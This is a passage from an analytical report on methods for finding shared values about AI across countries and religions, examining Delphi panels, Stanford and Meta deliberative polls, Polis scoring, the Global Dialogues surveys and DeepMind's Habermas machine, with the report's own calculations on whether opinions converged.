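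Overall, 75% of the statements about limits reached strong agreement, compared with 42% of the theological and ethical ones. Winiger suggests this may be what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, where people accept a rule without sharing the theory behind it. The statements on ritual support this reading fairly well, but those on moral decisions support it less because they make different claims. A panellist could want to limit AI's role in moral decisions and also think that these decisions belong to the patient, not to a religious authority.

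The percentages also make some of the agreement look closer than it is. Nearly 95% agreed that AI should only be a support tool, with a human holding final responsibility, and 71% agreed that AI may provide care independently for simple or routine tasks. Given the number of people who responded to each statement, more than half of the panel must have agreed with both. They may have had different tasks in mind for the two statements, but a developer would need to know which tasks.

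The answer options also affected the level of agreement. In the first round, 57 of the 76 panellists who gave a rating (75%) agreed that the benefits of AI in spiritual care outweigh the risks. When the second questionnaire also offered "about equal" and "do not know or it depends", 38 of 83 (46%) said the benefits outweigh the risks.

#### Religion and region

The team compared subgroups and found few reliable differences. European panellists gave higher priority to chaplains' ability to reflect on how AI affects their care, while North Americans put more weight on AI's benefits for screening patients and deciding who needs help first. No differences by religious affiliation remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

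This is weak evidence that religions agree. Of the 83 people in the second round, 53 identified as Christian, four as Jewish, three as Buddhist and three as Muslim, and 16 did not report an affiliation. A statement could have reached 96% agreement even if all three Muslims rejected it, and 88% even if every Jewish, Buddhist and Muslim panellist did. Winiger acknowledges that, with so few non-Christians, the panel may have missed differences between traditions.

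Although the study was described as international, 54 panellists came from North America and 26 from Europe, with only two from Asia and one from Oceania. Schifano and Niederberger report that mixed panels generally reach consensus on fewer points than uniform ones, so the narrow range of backgrounds may have made agreement easier. Nobody was on the panel as a patient, and three members of the research team took part as panellists.

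#### What changed between rounds

Panellists rated only ten items twice. The team planned to stop once the response rate fell below 70% or at least 70% of these items were stable, meaning that a statistical test found no significant shift in their ratings. Seven of the ten were stable, just enough to stop. Even so, an average of 39% of panellists rated an item differently the second time.

The largest shift came on whether AI might in future take over some tasks related to spiritual care, where agreement rose from 54% to 80%. The panellists may have changed their minds about AI, but they may also have understood the question differently the second time. They had just read a list of possible tasks that included scheduling patients and producing reports, and 95% thought AI could eventually take those over. Someone who had first pictured a machine at a deathbed could now agree with administrative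 tasks in mind, even if her view of AI in care for the dying had not changed.

None of this measures convergence between traditions. The statements about specific limits appeared only in the second round, and the study had no comparison group.

### Why panellists change their ratings

A panellist who moves towards the group may have read a convincing argument, or may only have noticed that she was in the minority. In the second case, she may treat the majority's view as evidence that she has missed something, or she may not want to stand apart. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, conclude from research in social psychology that both pressures remain in Delphi studies despite the anonymity.

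Barrios and colleagues examined how panellists responded to the group's ratings in five Delphi studies with 628 mental health professionals from around the world. The panellists judged which aspects of patients' lives were relevant to treating schizophrenia. Before the last round, they saw their own earlier answers and the percentage of the group that had called each item relevant, but no reasons for those answers. They changed 11% of their answers.

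Support tended to grow when the percentage was 75% or higher and to shrink when it was lower. Random inconsistency can't explain the growth, since random changes would pull a figure of 90% back towards 50%. The drop in support for items below 75% is harder to interpret. The researchers had asked for the shortest possible list, so panellists may have read modest support as a good reason to drop an item.

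Barrios and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which panellists who received reasons changed their opinions less than those who received only statistics. This would be worrying for a values panel, because it suggests that some changes of opinion in an ordinary Delphi study have little to do with the merits of the case. But a reason can also persuade someone to keep a minority view, so the panellists who changed less did not necessarily ignore the arguments.

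People's own explanations are more encouraging. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, collected 2,298 reasons that patients and health professionals gave for changing a rating in three cancer surveys. The most common was time to reflect, at 23%, which suggests that some people would have changed their answers without any feedback. "Vicarious thinking", or considering somebody else's position, was second at 21%. In about two-thirds of those cases, people said other participants' scores had influenced them. Professionals reported vicarious thinking more often than patients in all three surveys.

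These explanations are only a partial guide, because many participants gave no reason and few people are likely to write that they changed their answer to fit in. Seeing other people's scores could produce sympathy or conformity. A doctor who learns that patients rate pain relief higher than she does may think harder about pain, or she may just copy their rating.

The best evidence on bringing groups closer to agreement comes from *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016). Patients and professionals rated items related to cancer surgery and breast reconstruction. Researchers randomly assigned them to see either their own group's scores or both groups' scores, shown separately. Across the three trials, patients and professionals agreed on 65% to 82% of the decisions about which items to keep when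 they saw only their own group's scores, and on 74% to 94% when they saw both.

Because participants were randomly assigned to the feedback they saw, the feedback probably caused the difference. But Schifano and Niederberger report that a later randomised study did not confirm the effect. Patients and surgeons also differ mainly in their experience of illness, so a surgeon has good reason to treat patients' ratings as information about what matters after an operation. A Catholic theologian may not see disagreement from most of the panel as a reason to revise her view of sacraments.

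These changes are also harder to judge on questions of value than in forecasting, where researchers can later check whether people who changed their answers came closer to the truth. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) did this in an experiment reported in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, and found that group size affected how likely people were to change their opinion but not how much their forecasts improved. No later event will settle whether the chatbot should have told the dying father the truth, so a values panel can't use accuracy to tell persuasion from conformity.

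The hospital could still separate some of the causes by dividing a larger panel at random into three parts. It would show one part only the group's ratings, show another only the reasons, and ask the third to rate again with no feedback. If all three parts changed their ratings by the same amount, the most likely explanation would be time to reflect. If only those who saw the ratings changed theirs, the hospital would have reason to distrust its consensus.

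### The policy Delphi

A convener can also drop the aim of consensus. In a policy Delphi, a variant that Murray Turoff introduced in 1970, participants still answer anonymously and in rounds, but the researchers try to find out how far apart the panellists' views are and why. In *The Delphi Technique*, Hsu and Sandford describe the purpose as generating the strongest possible opposing views for policymakers to consider. Pressure to conform is a particular problem here because it can remove the views the researchers are looking for.

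The hospital could give its panel several options for the chatbot: answer truthfully, call a nurse, ask the patient how much he wants to know, or send him to his family. Panellists would rate how desirable and feasible each option is and write the best case for their choice. In the next round they would read and reply to the opposing cases. The researchers would look for the source of each disagreement instead of averaging the ratings.

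They might learn that the doctor and the family disagree partly about whether patients suffer more when they hear bad news from a chatbot than from relatives. That is a factual question, which the hospital could investigate. They might also find that both sides would accept the chatbot asking the patient how much he wants to know, or that the family thinks asking would itself reveal the bad news. The hospital would learn more from either answer than from a median rating of the word "dignity".

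A policy Delphi can make a panel seem more divided than it is, because researchers look for the strongest opposing views. They should therefore also report how many people hold each one. The method also does not produce a rule, so the hospital still has to decide how the chatbot will answer the father, who may ask his question tonight.

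## Discussion in national and mixed groups

Members of a Delphi panel can revise their ratings over several rounds without hearing one another speak. A convener who wants people to talk can use parallel panels, in which national groups discuss the same questions separately, or a mixed panel, in which people from different countries or religions discuss them together.

The forums on AI that Stanford University has run with Meta and other companies are the best-documented discussions of AI values across countries. They consist mainly of parallel panels, so they are good evidence of how several publics respond to the same briefing and questions, but much weaker evidence of what happens when people from those countries talk to each other.

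### How a deliberative poll works

Stanford uses the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes its goal as finding out what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it more deeply. The method has six steps:

1. A polling firm surveys a large sample and asks who would be willing to take part.
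2. The organisers invite some of the willing people and keep the others as a control group, whose members only fill in the surveys.
3. Participants receive briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for experts.
5. Experts with competing views answer the questions in a plenary session, and the cycle of discussion and questions may repeat.
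6. Participants and controls answer the survey again.

If the hospital with the chatbot used this method, it would ask several hundred people whether the chatbot should tell a patient that he is dying. They would read the case for honesty and the case for leaving the news to the family, discuss them, question a palliative care doctor and a chaplain, and then answer again. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), which describes Stanford's software, gives a group size of 8 to 15 and explains that participants exchange viewpoints without having to reach consensus or convince each other. This produces individual opinions, which somebody else has to turn into a value statement.

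The groups meet by video, and the software moderates them. It manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet members, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda. Meta says participants can also get help with equipment, internet access and childcare, which should remove some of the barriers that keep poorer people off online panels.

### The forums from 2023 to 2025

| Forum | Countries | Participants | Who talked to whom |
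|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, AI chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Each country separately |
| October 2024, AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | Each country separately |
| November 2025, AI agents | India, United States | 503 | Probably each country separately |
| November 2025, AI wearables | India, United States | About 550 | Each country separately |

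The first of these forums has the most detailed published results. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,300 people in four countries that Meta had chosen. Of these, 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to the control group. Of those invited, 1,545 (38.9%) took part, with turnout ranging from 31.7% in Brazil to 44.0% in Spain. In the control group, 1,108 (73.8%) completed the second survey.

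Fewer than one in ten of the people surveyed spent a weekend discussing chatbots. YouGov weighted the answers by age, gender and education, but those weights can't correct for interest in AI. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. If AI enthusiasts in different countries are more alike than other people in those countries, the results could understate the differences between countries, which are the most important finding for a values panel.

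Participants discussed 38 proposals. The four countries came closest to agreement on users' control over their own data. After the discussions, between 78% and 88% in each country agreed that chatbots should use past conversations if the user knows about it and can see and delete the history. Support for using them without telling the user fell in every country, to between 25% and 38%.

Agreement was weaker on whether a chatbot should use a person's online activity to personalise its answers. In Brazil, 65% were in favour, compared with 32% in Germany. Adding the words "with the permission of the user" produced majorities in all four countries, but support was still 25 points higher in Brazil than in Germany.

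Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers the second forum, which had nearly 900 participants and 1,033 controls. Its questions were about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, people deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. Nigerians and South Africans presumably had to use English, so Hausa or Zulu speakers with little English could not have contributed much.

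Majorities again valued transparency, consent and control over their data. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* adds that participants preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones. Some opinions moved in the opposite direction from the year before. Support for the statement that people will feel less lonely with AI, for example, rose in all four countries in 2023 but fell in 2024. The countries, products and briefings had all changed, so it is impossible to say which caused the difference.

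Both reports caution against treating these events as international conversations. Each country had its own independently recruited sample, and participants from different countries did not debate each other. Stanford therefore describes the 2023 forum as "four independent deliberations" and the 2024 forum as five.

The sources for 2025 are less explicit. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the Industry-Wide Forum, which Stanford ran with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, as involving nationally representative samples of the United States and India, but does not mention mixed groups. A seminar notice on Stanford's news and events page, *Information Technology*, refers to "US national and India national projects". The page also states that the forums on wearables, held in the same month and the same two countries, were national deliberative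 polls. The American and Indian participants in the Industry-Wide Forum therefore probably never met.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants favoured using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, though they became more open to these if the user had to approve the final action. People in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture, and to ask about it instead of guessing from location or language. They agreed on a procedure for handling differences. Two users could get different answers under this procedure, so a developer can't infer from it which answer either of them should get. It could suit the hospital's patients better than any single rule about truth-telling.

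In the forums on wearables, mainly AI glasses, participants in the United States and India wanted users to control what the glasses record, but they disagreed about who should decide how the glasses are used in public. Americans preferred to leave this to individuals, while Indians slightly preferred the government to set the rules. A text saying that "users must have control" could win support in both countries without settling who sets the rules.

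Stanford's Alice Siu has announced a 2026 Industry-Wide Forum with more companies. Its results do not seem to be public yet.

### Whether the countries moved closer

Chang and colleagues report how opinion changed in each country, but do not calculate whether the countries converged. The gaps below were calculated for this report from their tables, by subtracting the lowest country's figure from the highest country's for each item, before and after the discussions.

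One proposal was that chatbots should draw on the perspectives of international organisations even where these conflict with local ones. Before the discussions, support was 70.0% in Brazil, 64.5% in Germany, 52.0% in the United States and 47.1% in Spain, a range of 22.9 points. Afterwards the range was 7.9 points, from 54.8% in the United States to 62.7% in Germany.

Across all ten proposals about sources and perspectives, the mean gap fell from 19.7 to 15.9 points. Six gaps narrowed, one stayed the same and three widened. Across eight general statements about AI, such as "AI chatbots are helping people become more creative", the mean gap rose from 15.4 to 18.9 points. Three of these gaps narrowed and five widened.

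The next table uses average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, because the percentages are not available for the control group. It gives results for the same ten proposals and for all 35 proposals that used the scale.

| Mean gap between highest and lowest country (0–10 scale) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten proposals on sources: participants | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| Ten proposals on sources: controls | 1.00 | 1.08 |
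| All 35 proposals: participants | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| All 35 proposals: controls | 0.89 | 0.94 |

By the test used for the hospital panel, the forum narrowed the gap by (1.35 − 1.04) − (1.00 − 1.08) = 0.39 points on the ten proposals and by about 0.2 points over all 35. Both effects are small on a 10-point scale, and there are several reasons to doubt them.

The participating groups started further apart than the controls and ended about as far apart as the controls. If part of their initial distance was due to chance in how people answered the first survey, some of it would have disappeared without the discussions. Participants and controls also differed in more than the discussions, because most controls answered the second survey, while most people invited to the forum did not attend.

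This problem is clearest in Germany, where participants and controls gave significantly different ratings to 13 of 36 proposals before any discussion, compared with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two. The largest apparent effect of the German discussions was a full point, on whether chatbots should rely mainly on the user's national organisations. It combines a rise of 0.48 among participants with a fall of 0.53 among controls, who had only filled in two surveys.

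The narrowing also depends heavily on Brazil and on a few questions. Two of the ten proposals accounted for more than two-thirds of the total fall in percentage points: the one on international organisations and another on using national organisations whatever their human rights records. On both, Brazilian support started highest and fell by 8 to 10 points. Several of the proposals are close variants of one another, so they are not ten separate tests.

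The gap between the highest and lowest country can also stay the same while countries' averages change. The average German rating on whether chatbots should be humanlike fell from 5.20 to 4.77, while the Spanish average rose from 4.80 to 5.57. The gap stayed at about 0.8 points because Brazil's average barely changed and was the highest both times.

The second forum also allows a comparison of the share of people who thought AI had positive impacts on their lives, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) lists for nine countries. Among the five countries of 2024, the gap between the highest and lowest shares widened from 14.5 points before discussion to 24.9 after. South Africa accounts for the change, since its share rose by about 1 point while the others rose by 8 to 12. Without South Africa, the gap would have been just under 6 points both before and after. Among the four countries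 of 2023, the gap was 27.8 points before discussion and 27.3 after.

Public opinion in the different countries often shifted in the same direction without converging. Support for using past conversations without informing the user fell by 7 to 11 points in every country, but the gap between countries grew from 11.2 to 13.2 points. The evidence for convergence in these forums is therefore weak and depends on the question.

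### How a shared briefing can narrow gaps

Even solid evidence that parallel panels converged would not show that participants had learned from another culture. They read material on the same proposals, so they may simply have adopted some of the same arguments.

Suppose people in each country give a weight *w* to the briefing and keep a weight of 1 − *w* on their previous opinion. If the briefing's arguments point towards a rating *b*, then:

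new rating = (1 − *w*) × old rating + *w* × *b*

If two countries start with ratings of 8 and 4, the briefing points towards 6 (*b* = 6) and *w* is 0.25, their ratings move to 7.5 and 4.5, and the gap falls from 4 points to 3. If the briefing pointed towards 10 instead, they would end at 8.5 and 5.5, again a gap of 3. When *w* and *b* are the same in every country, the gap shrinks by the same proportion whatever the value of *b*. A convener could therefore report convergence even after a badly slanted briefing.

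If countries give a briefing different weights, the gap between them can grow. For example, if the briefing points towards 10, a country that starts at 8 and gives it a weight of 0.5 moves to 9. A country that starts at 4 and ignores the briefing stays at 4, so the gap rises from 4 points to 5.

Something similar may explain why the gaps on general statements widened in 2023. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States but by less than 3 in Brazil. On a test question about AI "hallucinations" (plausible but false output), the share of correct answers rose by 20.5 points in Germany, about 16 in Spain and the United States, and 7.4 in Brazil. Brazilian participants may have found the material less clear or less relevant, or had less time to read it.

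Private reflection can also cause some of the opinion change that organisers credit to discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants worked through their views with an AI system before meeting a group. By the time the meeting began, they had changed their opinions more than the control group had, but their total change by the end was no larger than in the other conditions. Reflection seems to have made some of the change happen earlier.

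To measure the effect of contact itself, researchers would have to give everyone the same briefing and randomly assign people to national or mixed groups. The 2025 Indian and American samples would have suited such a test, but only for Indians who speak English comfortably, who are far from representative of the country.

### Panels that mix nationalities and religions

Mixed panels of ordinary citizens are rarer than parallel ones, largely because of language barriers. Europolis, the best-known deliberative poll of this kind, brought together 348 people from all 27 countries then in the European Union to discuss immigration and climate change. It took place in Brussels in May 2009, shortly before the European Parliament elections. People from different countries sat in the same small groups, and interpreters covered more than 20 languages.

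Clearly more participants intended to vote for a Green party after the event. However, this was a change in the sample as a whole, and it could have happened with every nationality shifting by the same amount. To study convergence, a researcher would need to know the distances between national groups and compare participants with people who read the same briefing at home.

Interpretation affects a discussion about values more than one about, say, carbon taxes. For example, an English and a French participant could both agree that the patient's "dignity" matters, although the word tends to mean different things in their countries. Even with a correct translation, nobody would notice that the two participants disagree about the father. A moderator in a mixed panel should probably ask for an example whenever people seem to agree on an abstract noun.

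The Global Assembly of 2021 aimed for a wider reach. Its organisers chose locations around the world through a lottery weighted by population, and local organisations then recruited residents. About 100 people met online around the time of the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The local organisations also hosted participants, providing an internet connection and helping with translation. This allowed people who had no computer and spoke no English to take part, but they depended on a host to convey what they meant.

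The assembly wrote a joint declaration and presented it at the conference. Like any signed text, the declaration does not measure how far members' views converged. A group of 100 is also too small for reliable national comparisons, because most countries have one member or none.

A large forum doesn't guarantee contact between people from different countries, either. Stanford's forum on bullying in the Metaverse, which preceded those on generative AI, had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries. A participant in such an event may spend the whole weekend with compatriots unless the organisers deliberately mix nationalities in each room.

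Evidence on religious division comes from smaller events about local questions. In 2007, a deliberative poll in Omagh, Northern Ireland, brought Catholic and Protestant parents together to discuss the future of local schools. Afterwards, participants were more likely to see members of the other community as trustworthy and open to reason. This is close to what Dryzek and Niemeyer call meta-consensus.

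Omagh is encouraging for panels on AI, but the parents had a good deal in common. They spoke the same language, lived in the same district and needed schools for their children. A Catholic from Brazil and a Muslim from Nigeria who discuss a chatbot for dying patients share much less, and they may never see each other again. (Experiments on contact between members of different faiths add further evidence, though most did not test deliberation.)

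Parallel panels let people speak freely in their own language, and a member of a small country or religion doesn't have to defend it to strangers. The hospital might do best to start with separate groups, where families can explain their customs without translation, and then bring some members of each group together.

### Whether discussion makes groups more extreme

Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to polarise groups. If most members already lean one way, they will hear more arguments for that side and may want to show that they belong, so they end up leaning further that way. This would be a serious problem for parallel national panels. If one country mildly favours letting families decide what a patient is told and another mildly opposes it, separate discussions at home could move the two further apart.

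Fishkin replies that Sunstein's argument applies to a kind of discussion that deliberative polls are designed to avoid. The briefing presents both sides even if nobody in the room holds one of them. Moderation stops the most confident members from taking over, and experts disagree with each other in front of everyone. Members give their final answers individually instead of reaching a group verdict. Organisers also assign people to rooms at random, as *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes for three polls on Stanford's platform, so members can't choose to join people who think like them.

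Random assignment also makes the objection testable, because by chance some rooms contain more supporters of a proposal than others. If discussion polarises, rooms that start with more supporters should tend to become more supportive, and those that start with more opponents should tend to become more opposed.

*DeliberationBench* summarises research by Fishkin and colleagues that found significant depolarisation on divisive issues, but notes that the effect appeared on complex policy matters rather than symbolic questions tied to identity. How an AI agent should handle personal data is a policy matter of this kind. Whether a machine may lead a prayer, or whether a family's silence is a lie, may well be symbolic questions, for which past polls are a less reliable guide to whether discussion would reduce polarisation.

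The 2023 tables allow a rough check at the national level, which is again this reference's own calculation. It averages the ratings of each of the 35 proposals within each of the four countries. About 70% of the participants' averages moved away from 5, the middle of the scale. The average distance from the middle rose by 0.17 points among participants and by 0.02 among controls.

Opinion in each country therefore became slightly firmer, as Sunstein's argument would predict. But the shift is small, and good arguments could have caused it as easily as group pressure, for instance by persuading people who mildly opposed secret use of their conversations to oppose it more strongly. National results also cannot show what happened in individual rooms. On at least one proposal, opinion became less firm. People in all four countries leaned against letting informed users have any relationship they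 like with a chatbot, including a romantic one, and all four averages moved towards the middle.

Differences within countries also changed unevenly. In Brazil, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from 7 to 14 points. In Spain, the gender gap on romantic use fell from about 19 to 12 points. Chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer in their views. A country's average view can therefore move towards another country's while its own citizens grow further apart.

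### Whether the organisers steer the result

Organisers choose the topic, the proposals, the briefing and the experts. Meta takes part in these choices for its own forums, and it will also use the answers. It selected the countries in 2023, and it says it develops the educational material with Stanford and other outside experts. Advisory committees vet the briefings, but in 2023 many of the experts came from that year's committee, so they could easily have the same blind spots as the briefings.

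The share of participants who thought AI had positive impacts rose in every national sample in all three years, by between 1 and 12 points. This result deserves scrutiny because companies that sell AI would presumably welcome it. Chang and colleagues give no control group figures for that question, so it is unclear how much of the 2023 rise the forum caused.

The discussions may not have caused this change. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 percentage points during the 2023 forum. The invitation apparently prompted some people to try a chatbot, and they may have liked it.

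Other opinions moved against what a company would probably want, which is hard to reconcile with a crude attempt to sell the product. After the forum on AI wearables, 73% of American participants opposed glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically determine when to record, up from 55% before. Support for having no rules on the use of AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%.

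To address the charge that participants are steered, Fishkin's method relies mainly on balance among the experts and among the people who review the briefing. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics from two Indian institutions. This outside review can catch a false claim or a missing argument, but it gives less protection against a narrow agenda.

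Many of the 2023 proposals came in pairs that differed only in whether the user is informed. Most people will choose a chatbot that is as humanlike as possible "if the user is informed" over one that is so "even if the user is not informed". Transparency then emerges as a shared value of four nations, partly because the organisers repeatedly offered it as an option. None of the proposals was about whether companies should offer such chatbots at all.

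The hospital would face the same temptation. If its proposals all concern how gently the chatbot should break bad news, a panel may agree that it should be gentle without considering whether a machine should deliver the news at all. The hospital could let a group of patients and relatives write some of the proposals. It could also commission two briefings from people who disagree, randomly assign each to half of the participants, and compare the two groups' answers to see how much the briefing affected them.

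A deliberative poll may also go out of date quickly. In October 2023, 50% of American participants arrived believing that AI had positive impacts on their lives. In November 2025, only 38% of a new American sample did, and the figure rose to 47% after the briefing and discussions, still below the 2023 starting level. Developments outside the forum over those two years seem to have changed opinion more than a weekend of discussion did.

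## Online dialogues at scale and statements drafted by machine

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* puts the cost of an in-person deliberative poll at $1 million to $2 million, and that of a global assembly at more than $10 million. The organisation, a nonprofit research lab, says its first online dialogue was 10 to 100 times cheaper and reached 1,200 people in 68 countries.

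Most of the saving comes from replacing conversation with short written statements and votes. The best-known software for this is Polis. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, participants write statements of under 140 characters, and the software sends them semi-randomly to other participants, who click agree, disagree or pass. Nobody has to read every statement, so hundreds of thousands of people can take part. A participant who dislikes a statement can vote against it or write a rival one.

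The software then sorts participants into opinion groups, whose members tend to vote alike. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes how participants can see which group they belong to, what the other groups think and where all the groups agree. They get this feedback while voting is still open.

### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis looks for bridging statements by estimating, for each opinion group, the chance that a random member would agree with a statement. The Computational Democracy Project multiplies these estimates together:

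score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 matter only when there are few votes. A group that hasn't voted gets an estimate of 1/2. If three members vote and all agree, the estimate is 4/5 rather than 1, because three votes are weak evidence of unanimity. With 300 votes, all in agreement, it is 301/302.

Suppose the hospital with the chatbot runs a Polis conversation, and the software finds two groups of equal size. The table leaves out the small correction.

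| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always tell a patient who asks" | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 0.285 |
| "Ask the patient how much he wants to know" | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The first statement has the higher average, but the second has the higher product because multiplication heavily penalises a statement that one group dislikes, however enthusiastic the other group is.

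*Community by Design* (2025) calls the product rule "largely ad hoc". A statement with 90% support in one group and 45% in the other scores 0.405 and beats the 60–60 statement, even though most of the second group doesn't support it. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) instead scores a statement by its lowest level of agreement in any group, so the 60–60 statement wins. But if a group has only a few members, a statement can get a low score by chance.

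The choice of groups matters more for a panel on religion and culture. Polis groups people by how they vote, so its groups need not match any faith or nation. Suppose one opinion group has 50 members, including three Muslims who vote like the rest on most questions. If those three reject a statement that machines may lead prayers and the other 47 accept it, the group's estimated agreement is still 48/52, or 92%. *Democratic Policy Development* describes experiments that defined the groups by age, gender, religion, race and political party. Grouping by religion would reveal the disagreement if enough Muslims took part.

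### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project runs the largest recurring online dialogue on AI. Its *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports six rounds in 2025 with over 10,000 participants from more than 70 countries. But *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists only 7,522 participants in the first seven waves, or roughly 1,000 in each. The higher total may include participants in the organisation's other projects.

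*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) describes how the company Prolific recruits participants. Prolific groups countries into regions and gives each region places in proportion to its population, so if 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the sample comes from there. It also balances the sample by sex and country in regions where it has many members. Where it has few, anyone in the region can join on a first-come, first-served basis, so people from one or two well-connected countries could fill the region's quota.

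Participants spend about 30 minutes on Remesh, a platform where they answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. Remesh translates the answers as they come in, so a Brazilian can vote on something an Indonesian has just written. Participants have more contact across borders than they did in the Stanford forums, but it is brief and consists mostly of reading and voting. Each person votes on only a few answers, and software estimates how they would have voted on the others.

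Hadfield and Konya measured how closely the samples match the world's population. To calculate their index, they add up the absolute differences between each group's share of the sample and its share of the population, halve the total, and subtract the result from 1. If two groups each make up half of a population but 80% and 20% of the sample, the index is 1 − (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.7.

The Global Dialogues' average score is 0.99 for gender and 0.81 for religion. For combinations of country, gender and age, the average is 0.34, although a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could reach 0.79. In recent rounds, 67% of participants were under 35. Weighting can correct some of this imbalance, but it makes the estimates less precise. After weighting by country, gender and age, a typical wave is about as precise as a random sample of 189 people. The margin of error would be about 7 percentage points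 instead of 3, even if the participants were otherwise typical of their groups. They probably aren't, since they all have reliable internet access and have signed up for paid research.

#### Where regions agreed and where they split

In the sixth round, on AI agents, around eight in ten participants preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if asking makes them slower. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* also reports that 94% of people who use AI at work every day want a person to step in when it makes an error.

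Regions differed over whom they trust to oversee AI. Participants in Asia had relatively high trust in AI companies and lower trust in government, while Europeans leaned towards public institutions. Africans and Middle Easterners had moderate trust in AI and strongly wanted human oversight. The contrast between Asia and Europe may be smaller than it sounds. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* gives Asia's "high" trust in AI companies as 31.9%, but its *How the World Lives with AI* reports about 34% for all participants over the year. The two figures may come from different rounds or count the answers differently.

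Other headline figures also need checking. The organisation's review of 2025 reports that 58% of participants agreed AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. Its index report, published a month later, gives 37% for nearly the same question and reports 58% as the share who trust chatbots more than representatives. The 37% figure is more plausible because the sixth round found 38% and the ninth 36.6%.

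The eighth round, published in May 2026, is the most informative about shared values because participants were also asked for their reasons. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 1,041 people in 64 countries chose between two futures in which AI does most tasks. Of these, 52% preferred a society that guarantees jobs and 39% preferred one that guarantees an income. Guaranteed jobs led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, and more narrowly in North America.

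Participants disagreed far more about the reasons for preferring jobs than about the preference itself. Among Indonesians, 75% agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption, compared with 10% of Buddhists. The exact figures are unreliable because a sample of this size probably includes only a few dozen Buddhists, and software may have estimated some of the votes. But several similar statements show gaps of 60 points or more.

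Participants also gave different reasons for sharing the wealth that AI creates. Overall, 46% said it should be shared because AI is built on shared human knowledge, and 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. In the Middle East and North Africa, compensation was the most common reason, at 50%. A value statement that called for sharing AI's benefits could win support in every region without settling why they should be shared or with whom. Compensation would go to people who have lost work, while wealth built on shared knowledge would presumably belong to everyone.

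A ninth round, held in August 2026, covered AI in democracy and included 1,103 people in 69 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project highlights a statement that humans should make the decisions because they are the ones affected. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with it, which is broad support but not necessarily a majority in each group.

### Whether anyone was asked twice

All of these results describe opinions at one moment. The Collective Intelligence Project calls its Global Dialogues longitudinal because, according to its *Global Dialogues*, it repeats certain questions in every round, but it draws a separate sample each time. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports a slight rise with each of three rounds between March and August 2025 in agreement that AI could make better decisions than government representatives. Different people answered each time, so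 the rise may reflect who took part, and later figures suggest that it did not continue.

The organisation planned to introduce longitudinal panels, which could follow the same people over time, in 2026. Its posts on the rounds published in May and August 2026 include no second measurement of the same participants and no comparison of their opinions before and after they read one another's answers. The Global Dialogues are therefore useful for finding overlap between regions, but they provide no evidence that opinions converged.

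### The Habermas machine

In Polis and Remesh, people write the statements and software sorts them. Researchers at Google DeepMind went further and had a language model write the common ground. They named their system, which they published in 2024, the Habermas machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

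1. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate group statements.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading candidates.
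5. Members rank these for themselves and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions and critiques, and the group votes again.

The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. Participants never interact directly, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so they learn about each other's views only through the machine's text.

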